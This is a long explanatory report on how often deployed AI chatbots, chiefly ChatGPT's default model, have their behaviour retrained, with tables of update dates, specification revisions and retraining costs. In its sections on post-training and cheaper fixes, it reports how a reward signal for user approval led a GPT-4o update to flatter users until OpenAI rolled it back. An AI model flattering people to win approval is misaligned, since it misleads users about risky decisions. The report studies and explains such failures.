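# How often deployed AI models have their values retrained, and what sets the pace

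## What changes when a deployed model is retrained

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, and developers keep changing how these models behave after release. A model may start to refuse a request it used to answer, stop flattering its users, or respond differently to someone in distress. The cause is often retraining, in which the developer trains the model further or replaces it with a newly trained one. Sometimes the developer changes only the software around the model. Both are behavioural updates, meaning any change to a deployed model that alters how it responds.

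A service's update interval is the time between one behavioural update and the next. It matters to users because they get used to a model's manner. It matters to auditors and government safety institutes because they test one version of a model, and their results may not hold for the next.

### How post-training works

Training a language model means adjusting its weights, the very large set of numbers on which its behaviour depends. The weights determine how likely the model is to produce each possible next word, given the text so far.

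In pre-training, the first stage, the developer has the model predict the next word across an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The resulting model has a good command of grammar, facts and many styles of writing, but it only continues whatever text it receives. If that text is a request for a recipe, the model may continue it with a second person asking for the same recipe, as might happen on a web forum.

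Post-training follows, and gives the model its manner, values and refusals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. The company starts with supervised fine-tuning on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses and the company's software scores them.

Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant and asks a model whether that is a good idea. For fine-tuning, somebody writes a good answer, and the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce that answer, word by word.

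Writing good answers is slow, so developers also have the model produce two answers to the same prompt and collect judgements of which is better. For example, one answer praises the user's loyalty and urges them to go ahead, while the other points out that they could lose everything and asks how long they could live on what remained. A person, or another AI model acting as grader, picks the second. Records of many such choices make up the preference data.

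The developer uses these records to train a reward model, a separate model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a score. In a common version of the method, the difference between two scores stands for the probability that a grader would prefer one answer to the other:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of B − score of A))

If the reward model gives A a score of 0.4 and B a score of 1.6, the formula yields about 77% for B. Since the grader did choose B, training pushes the two scores a little further apart. After many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score answers that no person has ever looked at. (Some developers skip this step and train the language model on the pairs directly.)

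Reinforcement learning comes next. The language model answers the prompt again, the reward model scores the new answers, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. One adjustment might raise the share of cautious answers to the restaurant question from 40% to 41%. The training run repeats this for many prompts. Data made from the responses of the model being trained is called on-policy data. Stored preference data often comes from an earlier model, whose responses can increasingly differ from those of the model being trained.

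In practice there is more than one score. OpenAI combines reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules and popular with users, and OpenAI states that the choice of signals and their relative weighting shape the behaviour that results. The restaurant example shows how much the weighting can matter. Suppose the developer adds a second signal, which predicts whether a user would click "thumbs up":

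| | Answer A (flattering) | Answer B (cautious) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Thumbs-up signal | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Combined, 80% reward model and 20% thumbs-up | 0.72 | 1.38 |
| Combined, half and half | 1.20 | 1.05 |

Training with the first mix makes the model more cautious, while training with the second makes it more flattering, even though nobody changed the preference data or set out to reward flattery. OpenAI suspects that a similar shift contributed to the flattery in a GPT-4o update that it withdrew within days in April 2025.

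Retraining a deployed model means repeating some of its training. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments to the training process separately and then combines them into a single updated model, so an update that its developers think of as "better at following instructions" may include a dozen other changes.

Retraining also affects a model's responses to prompts that the developer did not have in mind. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) points out that safety training sits in the same weights as everything else, with no firewall between them. Training that makes a model more careful about savings may also make it tiresomely careful about recipes. A behaviour that was acceptable before an update and is worse after it is called a regression. If the regression is bad enough, the developer may resort to a rollback,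 withdrawing the update and serving the earlier version again.

### What "values" means for a model

For judging updates, a model's values are its stable tendencies in what it does, refuses, encourages and admits, which anyone can observe in its behaviour. The word can also suggest inner convictions, but judging an update doesn't require knowing whether the model has them. How often a model admits a mistake is a separate question from whether it "really" cares about honesty.

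Researchers can measure how often a model shows such tendencies by testing it against its developer's behaviour specification, which describes how the developer wants its models to behave. OpenAI's specification is the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is a constitution for Claude. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 short conversations, each aimed at one clause of the Model Spec. An automated grader scored every response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliance. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

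These figures need some care because the older models finished training before the current text of the Spec existed, so they were graded partly against rules they hadn't been trained on. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because a trivial clause counts as much as a serious one. The scores are more useful for comparing models section by section, because an overall score can stay the same while a model becomes more honest and less careful.

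### Why a model in service stays fixed

A deployed chatbot normally doesn't learn from the people who talk to it. Producing an answer uses the model's weights without changing them, and the developer adjusts them in a separate process at another time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Conversations can still affect later versions, because a developer may collect feedback from them, train a new version on it, test that version and then release it.

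Freezing the weights also makes safety tests worth running, because until the next update, people use the same model that the evaluator examined. Continual learning, in which the weights change during use, would remove that assurance. The Initiative wrote in January 2026 that the leading models did not yet use it at scale.

A chatbot can recall earlier conversations without any change to its weights. A service with a memory feature stores notes about the user as text and gives them to the model along with the new message. A service that searches documents does much the same with what it finds. Because the notes are stored outside the model, they can outlast it. OpenAI tells users in *What to expect when models change* that their earlier conversations and the background they have shared can carry over to a newer model, though its tone or style may change.

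### The layers of a deployed system

What a user meets is more than a set of weights. Between the person and the model there are usually several other parts, and a developer can change each of them without any training:

- The system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider places before every conversation. It might ask for short answers or a warm tone.
- Filters, also known as classifiers, are smaller models that screen requests or responses and can block them.
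- A router picks which of several models will handle a message.
- Further settings determine which tools and documents the model can use, and how long it may reason before it answers.

OpenAI has changed behaviour through most of these. In January 2026 it made the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing the system prompt, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The same month it shortened the reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because users seemed to prefer faster responses. It also accidentally shortened the reasoning time of the "Extended" setting, and took more than three weeks to restore it. During that time, people who had chosen that setting for hard questions got less reasoning, even though the model had not changed.

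Filters can make the same model weights behave differently on different services. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what providers disclose about changes after release, reports that Microsoft's Azure cloud service filters content by default for OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own service for developers does not.

Sometimes a developer retrains a model and also changes which conversations are sent to it. ChatGPT's router used to send conversations with signs of acute distress to slower reasoning models. In October 2025 OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, to handle distress better, and then had the router send it many of those conversations. A user who noticed a difference could not have told how much came from the new weights and how much from being switched to a different model.

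Abraham and Bucknall sort all such changes into three groups. Model-layer changes affect the weights, through post-training or compression that stores them less precisely. System-layer changes affect the prompt, filters, router, tools and settings. Surface-layer changes are differences between the places where people reach the model, such as a chat app and a programming interface. Any of them can be a silent update, a change in behaviour made without public notice that ties it to a named version and date. An unannounced new filter counts even if the weights have not changed.

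### Snapshots, aliases and the two front doors

Developers of other software use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send it text and get a response. They have to name the model they want, and there are two kinds of name.

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, usually with a dated name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. An alias is a lasting name that the provider can point at successive snapshots. People who use an alias get better versions without editing their programs, but they also get changes they did not ask for. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, kept the name deepseek-chat while the model behind it went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, Anthropic has used undated names for fixed snapshots, so users have to check the provider's documentation to tell whether an undated name is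 an alias.

Even a snapshot fixes only the model's weights, so the provider may still change a filter or setting around them.

People who use the chat app often get something different from people who use the API. The provider chooses the app's model, adds its own system prompt and router, and can replace the model for everyone overnight. Businesses that have built products on the API need more warning, so older models tend to last longer there. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT in October 2026, it left API access unchanged, according to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* on Releasebot, a site that collects such announcements. A researcher who tests a model through the API may therefore be testing one that app users can no longer reach, or the same weights without the app's instructions.

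### Three timetables

The behaviour specification, the weights and the layers around the weights change on different schedules, and one can change without the others.

Layers around the model, such as the system prompt, can change fastest, since editing a prompt requires no training. New weights require data, a training run and tests. How fast a specification changes depends on how quickly people agree on it. At OpenAI, anyone on staff can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the writers usually aim zero to three months ahead of the present, so the Spec partly describes current models and partly sets a target for later ones.

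Late training is only one reason a model may depart from the Spec. Training can also accidentally teach something contrary to the Spec, or teach the right answer for the wrong reasons, so that the behaviour fails in a new situation. OpenAI treats a mismatch between the model's behaviour and the Spec as a bug, and may fix it by changing either one.

A model can also be retrained before the Spec is updated. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI announced its retraining of GPT-5 Instant for conversations with people in distress. The Spec's expanded guidance on mental health, with new material on delusions and mania, followed on 27 October. Using the Spec's update to date the change in behaviour would therefore give a date more than three weeks too late.

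A large revision of a model's written guidelines does not necessarily mean a large change in its behaviour. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions passage by passage. He objected to several changes, including the loss of sections on loving humanity and being curious, but found the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. It remained a set of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's constitution puts more weight on character.

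OpenAI said that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new text and that it was testing new training methods to teach the values (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). On the same day, it released an update to GPT-6 in ChatGPT that made responses more concise and less flattering. The update went to people on the free and cheapest plans and to those who had not signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers kept their existing main GPT-6 model and would get the new version only after using up their message allowance.

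## Counting how often models are updated

Going by OpenAI's dated announcements of changes to ChatGPT's behaviour, the model that answers everyday messages on the free plan has changed about once every four weeks since August 2025. Changes that clearly involved new weights came about once every nine weeks.

### How to count

An update count should cover one service and one group of users. OpenAI runs many models at once, and adding up all their updates would give a rate that no single user experiences. For ChatGPT, the most useful choice is the model that answers ordinary messages by default. Since August 2025 this has mostly been Instant, a model that responds without long reasoning. OpenAI calls it "the daily driver for hundreds of millions of people" in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026).

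The second step is to collect the records. OpenAI keeps release notes for its models and a separate, much longer list, *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, for the whole app. Neither is complete, so counting updates requires both.

The next step is to sort each entry by what OpenAI changed. An entry counts as new weights if it introduces a newly named model or snapshot, or mentions training. It counts as a system prompt change only if OpenAI describes it as one. All other entries count as unclear. On 10 February 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.2 Instant "improves response style and quality", which could mean retraining or new instructions. The update also reached the API, where ChatGPT's own system prompt does not apply, so retraining seems more likely. The entry still counts as unclear because OpenAI did not say which it was.

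The last step is to count the days between each date and the next and take the median, the middle value when the gaps are sorted by size. One very long gap would pull up the average but hardly affect the median. The dates are only accurate to within a few days, because each marks the start of a rollout. GPT-5.1, for instance, went to paying users first and free users later.

### GPT-4o from August 2024 to April 2025

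OpenAI's model release notes contain six general updates to GPT-4o over this period:

| Date | Announced change | Type | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Aug 2024 | Responses that users tended to prefer | New weights | – |
| 3 Sep 2024 | Better use of uploaded files and memory | Unclear | 22 |
| 20 Nov 2024 | More natural writing | Unclear | 78 |
| 29 Jan 2025 | More recent knowledge, better at science, more emojis | New weights | 70 |
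| 27 Mar 2025 | Better at following instructions, clearer style | New weights | 57 |
| 25 Apr 2025 | More active in guiding conversations | New weights | 29 |

The median gap is 57 days. The 25 April note does not mention training, but OpenAI's later explanation of the flattery in that update does.

In the same explanation, OpenAI wrote that it had released "five major updates" to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since launch. It must have considered at least one of the six too small to include, or aimed at something other than those qualities.

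Some of the notes are too vague to show how large a change was. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote that it would like to describe exactly how the new responses differed, but that how to measure and communicate such differences was still a research problem. When it updated GPT-4o mini that November, it named the plans that would receive the new version but did not describe what had changed.

The median also depends on two borderline entries. On 3 October 2024, OpenAI released a test version of GPT-4o trained to work with canvas, a shared writing space. On 29 April 2025, it rolled back the update of 25 April. Counting the canvas version lowers the median to 39 days, and counting the rollback as well lowers it to 30. Both choices are defensible, because the canvas version involved new training, though only for some users, and a rollback changes a model's behavior as much as an update does. Anyone who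 quotes an update interval should therefore state the counting rule.

OpenAI's notes list no new GPT-4o weights in the 100 days between the rollback and GPT-5's release. The only GPT-4o entry in that time was a system prompt change on 12 May, meant to make the model use its image generator when asked for a picture.

### ChatGPT's everyday model since August 2025

The later series needs more sources, though OpenAI's two sets of notes cover most of it. *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (News Wire, 2026) gives the October 2026 dates for each plan, and *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026) reports the same rollout. MacRumors (2026) dates the latest change to November. Sol and Luna are OpenAI's names for different models within one generation. In the chat part of ChatGPT, users on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan get Luna, while users on the other paid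 plans get Sol.

| Date | Change to the everyday model | Type | Days since previous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 becomes the default | New weights | – |
| 15 Aug 2025 | Warmer personality | Unclear | 8 |
| 3 Oct 2025 | Better handling of distress | New weights | 49 |
| 12 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1 Instant | New weights | 40 |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Instant | New weights | 29 |
| 22 Jan 2026 | More conversational personality | System prompt only | 42 |
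| 10 Feb 2026 | More measured tone | Unclear | 19 |
| 3 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | New weights | 21 |
| 16 Mar 2026 | Fewer teasing phrases at the end of answers | Unclear | 13 |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | New weights | 50 |
| 28 May 2026 | Easier to read, fewer bullet points | Unclear | 23 |
| 24 Jun 2026 | Better at advice and complex requests | Unclear | 27 |
| 6 Aug 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna (free), updated GPT-5.6 Sol (paid) | New weights for free users | 43 |
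| 7–8 Oct 2026 | GPT-6 Sol (paid), then GPT-6 Luna (free) | New weights | 63 |
| 29 Oct 2026 | More concise, less flattering (free) | Unclear | 21 |
| 23 Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol (paid) | New weights | 47 (paid) |

Free users got fifteen changes up to 29 October, with a median gap of 28 days between them. Plus and Pro subscribers did not get the October change to their main model but did get GPT-6.2 Sol, and their median gap was 34.5 days.

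Eight of the fifteen changes for free users clearly involved new weights, and the median interval between those eight was 63 days. If all six unclear entries were also retraining, the median would be 29 days. The true figure is probably between the two, and OpenAI could settle the matter by stating in each note whether the weights changed.

The measured pace also depends on which months are counted. From 10 February to 28 May 2026 the gaps were 21, 13, 50 and 23 days, with a median of 22, which is a faster pace than over the full fourteen months.

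A count of updates also treats large and small changes alike. The technology news site Neowin reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims on medicine, law and finance than GPT-5.3 Instant. The much narrower update of 16 March was meant to stop the model from ending its answers with lines such as "You'll never believe…".

OpenAI updated its slower reasoning models less often than its everyday model. Between August 2025 and early March 2026, it replaced its main Thinking model three times, after 97, 29 and 84 days, and changed the everyday model seven times.

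Much shorter intervals are technically possible, since Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has run a retraining cycle of about five hours.

### Different users, different dates

People who use ChatGPT on the same day may get models released at different times. OpenAI moved signed-out users to GPT-5 Instant on 22 October 2025, 76 days after signed-in users got GPT-5.

A user can talk to more than one generation of model in the same afternoon. When people reach their message limit, ChatGPT may switch them to a smaller fallback model, which OpenAI updates separately. GPT-5.5 Instant became the default on 5 May 2026, but its fallback was still GPT-5.3 Instant Mini until 6 July. During those two months, a user who reached the limit could notice a change in manner that wasn't caused by an update that day.

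ChatGPT's tools for longer tasks are also updated on their own schedule. MacRumors reports that the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 Sol was only for Chat, while the version in the Work and Codex tools did not change. The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore referred to at least two versions at once, and results from testing the Codex version might not hold for the Chat version.

### Missing and conflicting records

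Counting only the changes listed in the model release notes would raise the median for free users from 28 days to 57. Those notes leave out six default-model changes that appear in the ChatGPT notes, dated 15 August, 12 November and 11 December 2025 and 5 May, 24 June and 6 August 2026. Releasebot's copy of the model notes also leaves out the rollout of GPT-6 to free users.

That is the same as the median for GPT-4o, which also comes from the model notes. The two series therefore do not show that OpenAI now changes its everyday model more often than it did in 2024. Some or all of the apparent increase could come from the fuller record for the later period. The naming has certainly changed, and a new name makes a change easier to see. OpenAI kept the name GPT-4o through six updates, but between August 2025 and October 2026 it gave free users six newly named successors to GPT-5.

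Some updates never get an entry of their own. On 6 June 2025 OpenAI announced that it was rolling back a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, that it had deployed less than a week earlier. Its automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. Neither set of notes has an entry for the original deployment, so the public learned of the snapshot only because it failed. OpenAI may have made similar changes that it never mentioned because they worked, so the real intervals between updates may be shorter than those given above.

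Official pages can also contradict each other. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI announced a change to GPT-6 for Free and Go users, so they were already using it. Yet OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, which already included a model released on 26 October, still listed GPT-5.6 Luna for those plans. The release notes and press reports agree, so the help page was probably out of date and would have led an auditor to record the wrong model.

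Automatic counting introduces its own errors. Releasebot lists the arrival of GPT-6.2 in the API twice, on 17 and 18 November 2026, though both entries describe the same two models. It also did not record the Model Spec revision of 29 October until 6 November, either because OpenAI posted the note late or because Releasebot found it late. Either way, anyone relying on the feed would have believed for about a week that the old text was current.

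### How long old versions stay available

OpenAI's general rule is to keep a model in ChatGPT for 90 days after its successor comes out. In practice, this applies to paying users, who can select older models in the settings. Free users move to the new default model when it reaches them.

| Model | Became the default | Replaced | Withdrawn from ChatGPT | Days between replacement and withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
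| GPT-5 Instant | 7 Aug 2025 | 12 Nov 2025 | 13 Feb 2026 | 93 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 12 Nov 2025 | 11 Dec 2025 | 11 Mar 2026 | 90 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 11 Dec 2025 | 3 Mar 2026 | 12 Jun 2026 | 101 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 5 May 2026 | 6 Aug 2026 | 14 Oct 2026 | 69 |

The first GPT-5.6 model reached paid plans on 9 July, 97 days before OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.5, so the transition was longer than the figure for GPT-5.5 suggests. GPT-5.6 Sol may have less time, because OpenAI plans to remove it from Chat on 23 December 2026, 77 days after GPT-6 replaced it.

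GPT-5.1 Instant was the default for 29 days. A six-week outside evaluation that started on release day would have ended after most users had moved on to GPT-5.2.

People who stay with an old model experience fewer but larger changes. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 Instant, it moved people's conversations to GPT-5.3 Instant, skipping a generation. Conversations with GPT-5.2 later continued on GPT-5.5. Someone who had kept the older model for its manner got the effects of several updates at once.

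OpenAI left the API unchanged when it withdrew GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3 from ChatGPT, as with GPT-5.5. It released o3 in April 2025 and announced the model's retirement from ChatGPT thirteen months later, but developers could still use it through the API. A fixed snapshot in the API can remain available through several generations of the chat app, which makes it convenient for repeatable research.

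Unlike a dated model name, an alias can be pointed at a new model. In March 2025 OpenAI put its new GPT-4o behind the alias chatgpt-4o-latest immediately, and planned to bring the same improvements to a dated model some weeks later. Until then, developers who wanted the latest behaviour had to use an alias whose underlying model could change again. Later aliases differed in how much they could change. The name gpt-5.1-chat-latest ties developers to one generation, while GPT-5.5 Instant was available, according to Neowin, under the alias chat-latest, which doesn't specify a generation.

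DeepSeek documented ten releases behind the alias deepseek-chat in nineteen months, about nine weeks apart on average. A developer who tested a program only at the start would have tested only the first of the ten versions.

DeepSeek at least documented these releases. When a provider doesn't document a change, the alias looks the same from outside before and after it, so some researchers query APIs every hour to check for changes.

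Differences in naming also make it hard to compare companies. A list of model names would show most of OpenAI's recent changes to its default model, and should show Anthropic's too, as long as each undated Claude name keeps referring to one fixed snapshot. But it would show none of the changes to deepseek-chat. The intervals for ChatGPT therefore can't be used to estimate the pace at Anthropic, Google, xAI or Meta, each of which needs a count based on its own naming and notes.

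### The Future Society's count of 143 entries

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, reviewed changelog entries that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI published between October 2023 and January 2025. It sorted 143 updates into eight types and compared each type with the sources of "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from widely used models, described in the EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* summarises the results.

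The study found that 61.1% of updates could increase systemic risk by adding features, improving capabilities or bringing the model to more people. Only 4.8% focused on safety and security.

The study's 143 entries, spread over sixteen months and five companies, average about one per company every 17 days. That is far more frequent than the updates to GPT-4o, mainly because the study includes many changes that are not retraining. Its examples include a longer maximum output for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, web search in Mistral's chat app and the launch of Google's Gemini app on iPhones. Launching an iPhone app does not change a model's weights, though it is a reason to reassess the risks because more people can use the model.

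Other updates in the study did improve the models. On average, updated models were 10.2% more accurate on graduate-level questions and 32.3% more accurate on mathematical reasoning than their first releases. These gains support the researchers' case for paying attention to updates, but they don't show how many of the 143 updates involved new training.

The 61.1% is the share of updates that belong to types that could raise risk, so it measures potential harm rather than observed harm. No whole number of updates out of 143 gives 61.1% (87 would be 60.8% and 88 would be 61.5%), and none gives 4.8% either. The researchers may have left some entries out of this step or split others into several updates.

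The 4.8% covers only updates whose main purpose was safety. A developer can also include safety training in a general release without giving it a separate entry, so the figure doesn't show that developers spend little effort on safety. The share is similar in the ChatGPT series, where one of the sixteen changes, or about 6%, was mainly about safety. That was the October 2025 change for people in distress. Sixteen changes are too few for a precise comparison, but they show that the low share is not unique to the study.

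Counting entries in OpenAI's release notes for the ChatGPT app can overstate how often the model changes. The notes have entries on twelve days in August 2026, including news of restaurant bookings, sticker packs and a Linux app. One entry, on 6 August, reports a change to the default model. Two others report smaller changes to ChatGPT's answers, which began to make better use of attached documents and to take the user's local time into account.

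A strict count of model updates can also miss changes that matter. On 20 January 2026 OpenAI began to use a separate model to predict which users were under 18, so that it could apply its safeguards for teenagers. It acknowledged that the model would misclassify some adults as minors, and let them prove their age with a selfie. To such an adult, ChatGPT might suddenly have seemed stricter, although the model that answered had not changed. This kind of change belongs in a study of what users experience, but not in a study of retraining.

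### How often the written rules change

Behaviour specifications have dates as well. OpenAI's release notes record five revisions of the Model Spec since September 2025:

| Date | Main changes | Days since previous revision | Days since last change to the everyday model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 Sep 2025 | Rules for models that act on a user's behalf, new order of authority | – | 28 |
| 27 Oct 2025 | Delusions and mania, emotional reliance on the model | 45 | 24 |
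| 18 Dec 2025 | Principles for users under 18 | 52 | 7 |
| 18 Aug 2026 | Relationships with teenagers, false premises, limits of the model | 243 | 12 |
| 29 Oct 2026 | Reorganisation around five values | 72 | 0 |

The median gap is 62 days, about twice that of the everyday model. But one gap lasted eight months, from December 2025 to August 2026. During that time OpenAI changed the everyday model eight times and introduced three newly named models, but did not change its public description of how its models should behave. The August revision removed guidance written for models that could not reason before answering, which OpenAI by then considered outdated.

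Each revision came within four weeks of a change to the model. This is weak evidence that the two are connected, because when a model changes about once a month, almost any date falls within a few weeks of the last update. The content of the revisions is better evidence. The October 2025 revision covered mental health, as did the retraining just before it. The December 2025 revision was about teenagers, whereas OpenAI had presented GPT-5.2, released a week earlier, mostly as an improvement for work and study.

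New rules also don't guarantee better behaviour in the next model, so the date of a revision can't replace a test of the model. OpenAI added guidance on teenagers in August 2026 and released GPT-6 to free users in October. According to News Wire, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 had mixed results for teenagers, with some scores worse than before. Those tests may not have measured what the new guidance covered, so the results don't prove that the guidance was left out of training.

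Anthropic has left much longer between major versions of its rules. It published its first constitution for Claude in May 2023 and a rewritten one in January 2026. It released several generations of Claude in the 32 months between them.

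## Deciding whether to retrain: costs, substitutes and timing

A developer that wants to change how a deployed model behaves can retrain it now, change the system around it, or wait for the next planned model. For a large developer, the price of training probably matters less than the risk of a bad update and the date of the next release.

### What one retraining costs

OpenAI has described the steps of a GPT-4o update but not their costs, so any total has to be a sum of estimates for each step.

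Ordinary preference data is fairly cheap. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it costs $1.30 to have a person compare two responses. This figure comes from a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 and published roughly 45,000 samples, so it covers only labour, at older rates. The team paid between one and two cents for each synthetic pair, for which one model writes the responses and another picks the better one. At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or roughly 98,000 synthetic ones.

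The cheaper synthetic data also worked well. Banerjee and colleagues trained three small open models separately on synthetic and human data, and had a grader compare the results with reference answers. Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to $1,000. Human data did better on general helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. It never did better on summarising. These models are far smaller than those behind ChatGPT, so the dollar amounts would not apply to a large developer.

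Retraining on very little data can make a model worse. In one experiment, the grader preferred Qwen-2.5-7B's summaries to the reference 41% of the time before training. After training on 230 human comparisons, it preferred them only 20% of the time, and it took about 6,000 comparisons to get back to the starting level.

Collecting human comparisons takes time as well as money. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on training reward models, gives a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, so half a million pairs would cost $50,000 to $350,000. The paper's annotation took fewer than twenty people about nine months, while ChatGPT's everyday model got new weights about every nine weeks. A developer updating that often has to collect data continuously or reuse old data, which becomes less suitable as the model changes.

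Expert work costs much more per item. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, gathered information from 18 people who build or buy reinforcement learning tasks, each with an automatic way to grade the model's attempts. Several people quoted $200 to $2,000 per task, and contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Most of these tasks teach models to write code or use office software, so their prices are only a rough guide to the price of expert data on values, such as the advice from mental health experts that OpenAI used in its October 2025 retraining.

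The cost of computing depends heavily on the training method. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) describes fine-tuning a small model on 10,000 examples in about an hour, on a processor rented for $1.75 an hour. Having people label those examples would have cost $5,000 to $10,000. In large-scale reinforcement learning, computing can be the larger expense. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, of about $2,400 in computing for each task, which is more than most of the tasks cost to buy.

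These figures allow a rough budget for a medium-sized update. The quantities are invented, and only the unit prices come from the sources:

| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | 100,000 at $1.30 | $0.13m |
| Expert-written tasks | 1,000 at $200–2,000 | $0.2–2m |
| Computing for those tasks | 1,000 at $2,400 | $2.4m |
| Subtotal | | $2.7–4.5m |

The subtotal leaves out experiments that come before the final training run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development computing in 2024. The shares were 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. Much of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These percentages also cover pre-training, so multiplying the cost of a behavioural update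 by ten would not give a reliable estimate of its full cost. They do show that a final run can cost much less than the work needed to decide what to run.

Some retraining attempts also fail. In 2024 the software developer Simon Willison quoted Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who described training as "more discovery than invention" because the company often doesn't know exactly what will come out. If a developer rejects half of its candidate models, it pays for an average of two training runs per released update.

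Testing and staff time are harder to price. Before releasing an update to ChatGPT, OpenAI runs automated tests and safety evaluations, asks experienced employees to talk to the model at length, and tries it with a small number of users. For potentially more dangerous models, it adds red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke harmful behaviour. Most of this takes staff hours and adds days to the schedule.

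After the release, the developer usually serves the old and new versions at once, for about 90 days in ChatGPT's case, and both take up computing capacity. When OpenAI announced the retirement of o3 and GPT-4.5 in May 2026, it said that few people used its older models and that retiring them would help it serve the newer ones.

Business customers have costs of their own. VentureBeat, a technology news site, surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, Marshall (2026) reports that 47% of respondents' companies had replaced the model inside a working application in the past year. Among those:

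- 70% needed at least a few weeks of engineering work beyond the change of model, and 36% needed more than a month.
- 13% said the swap took almost no effort.
- 45% said that performance dropped and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the old model.

The survey covers any change of model, including a move to another provider, so an update within one family may take less work. But some work has to be repeated with every new model. Ren Zhang of PayPal told VentureBeat that the company had decided to do less fine-tuning of its own because it had to fine-tune again each time it replaced a model.

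Other customers seem to switch quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them* (Cawley, 2026) reports that an AI model's half-life is six weeks, based on data from Vercel, a company that hosts web software. Both findings can be true. Vercel's figure describes traffic, which a few fast-moving customers could dominate, whereas VentureBeat asked about replacing a model in an application people already depended on.

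A few million dollars is a small sum for the largest developers. Epoch AI, citing The Information, puts Anthropic's 2025 spending on training at $4.1 billion. An update costing $5 million would be about 0.1% of that, and one every week for a year would come to about 6%. Data suppliers are also large businesses. Scale AI, formerly one of the biggest, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm. So money alone doesn't explain why ChatGPT's weights change about every nine weeks instead of every week. For a small developer with a tenth of a percent of Anthropic's training budget, a single $5 million update would cost more than the whole year's budget.

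### Cheaper changes

Many faults don't need new weights. The speeds below are rough, and assume that the developer already has the tool in place:

| Change | Speed | Whom it reaches | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hours | Everyone on that service, but not on others that use the same model | Instructions have effects nobody expected |
| Filter | Hours to adjust, longer to train | Only requests or responses that it detects | Blocks harmless requests and misses harmful ones |
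| Routing | Hours to days | Only conversations that the router recognises | Sends them to the wrong model, or slows them down |
| Reasoning time | Hours | Everyone who uses that setting | Answers become less thorough without an obvious fault |
| User settings | At once | Only people who change them | The people most affected leave them alone |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | Every service that adopts the new weights | Regressions in unrelated behaviour |

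OpenAI's response to the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o too flattering shows how much faster changing a system prompt can be than replacing a model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and decided by Sunday that the model was behaving badly. Late that night it changed the system prompt, and it said this reduced much of the harm. It started the rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours even though the earlier model already existed. Training a corrected model would have taken longer.

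Developers can also use a prompt to change a model's manner when nothing has gone wrong. On 22 January 2026, OpenAI used one to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. People who disliked the new default could choose another style in the settings, or adjust details such as warmth and the number of emojis. Nineteen days later, OpenAI updated the model again to make it "more measured and grounded in tone", but didn't say whether the January change had gone too far.

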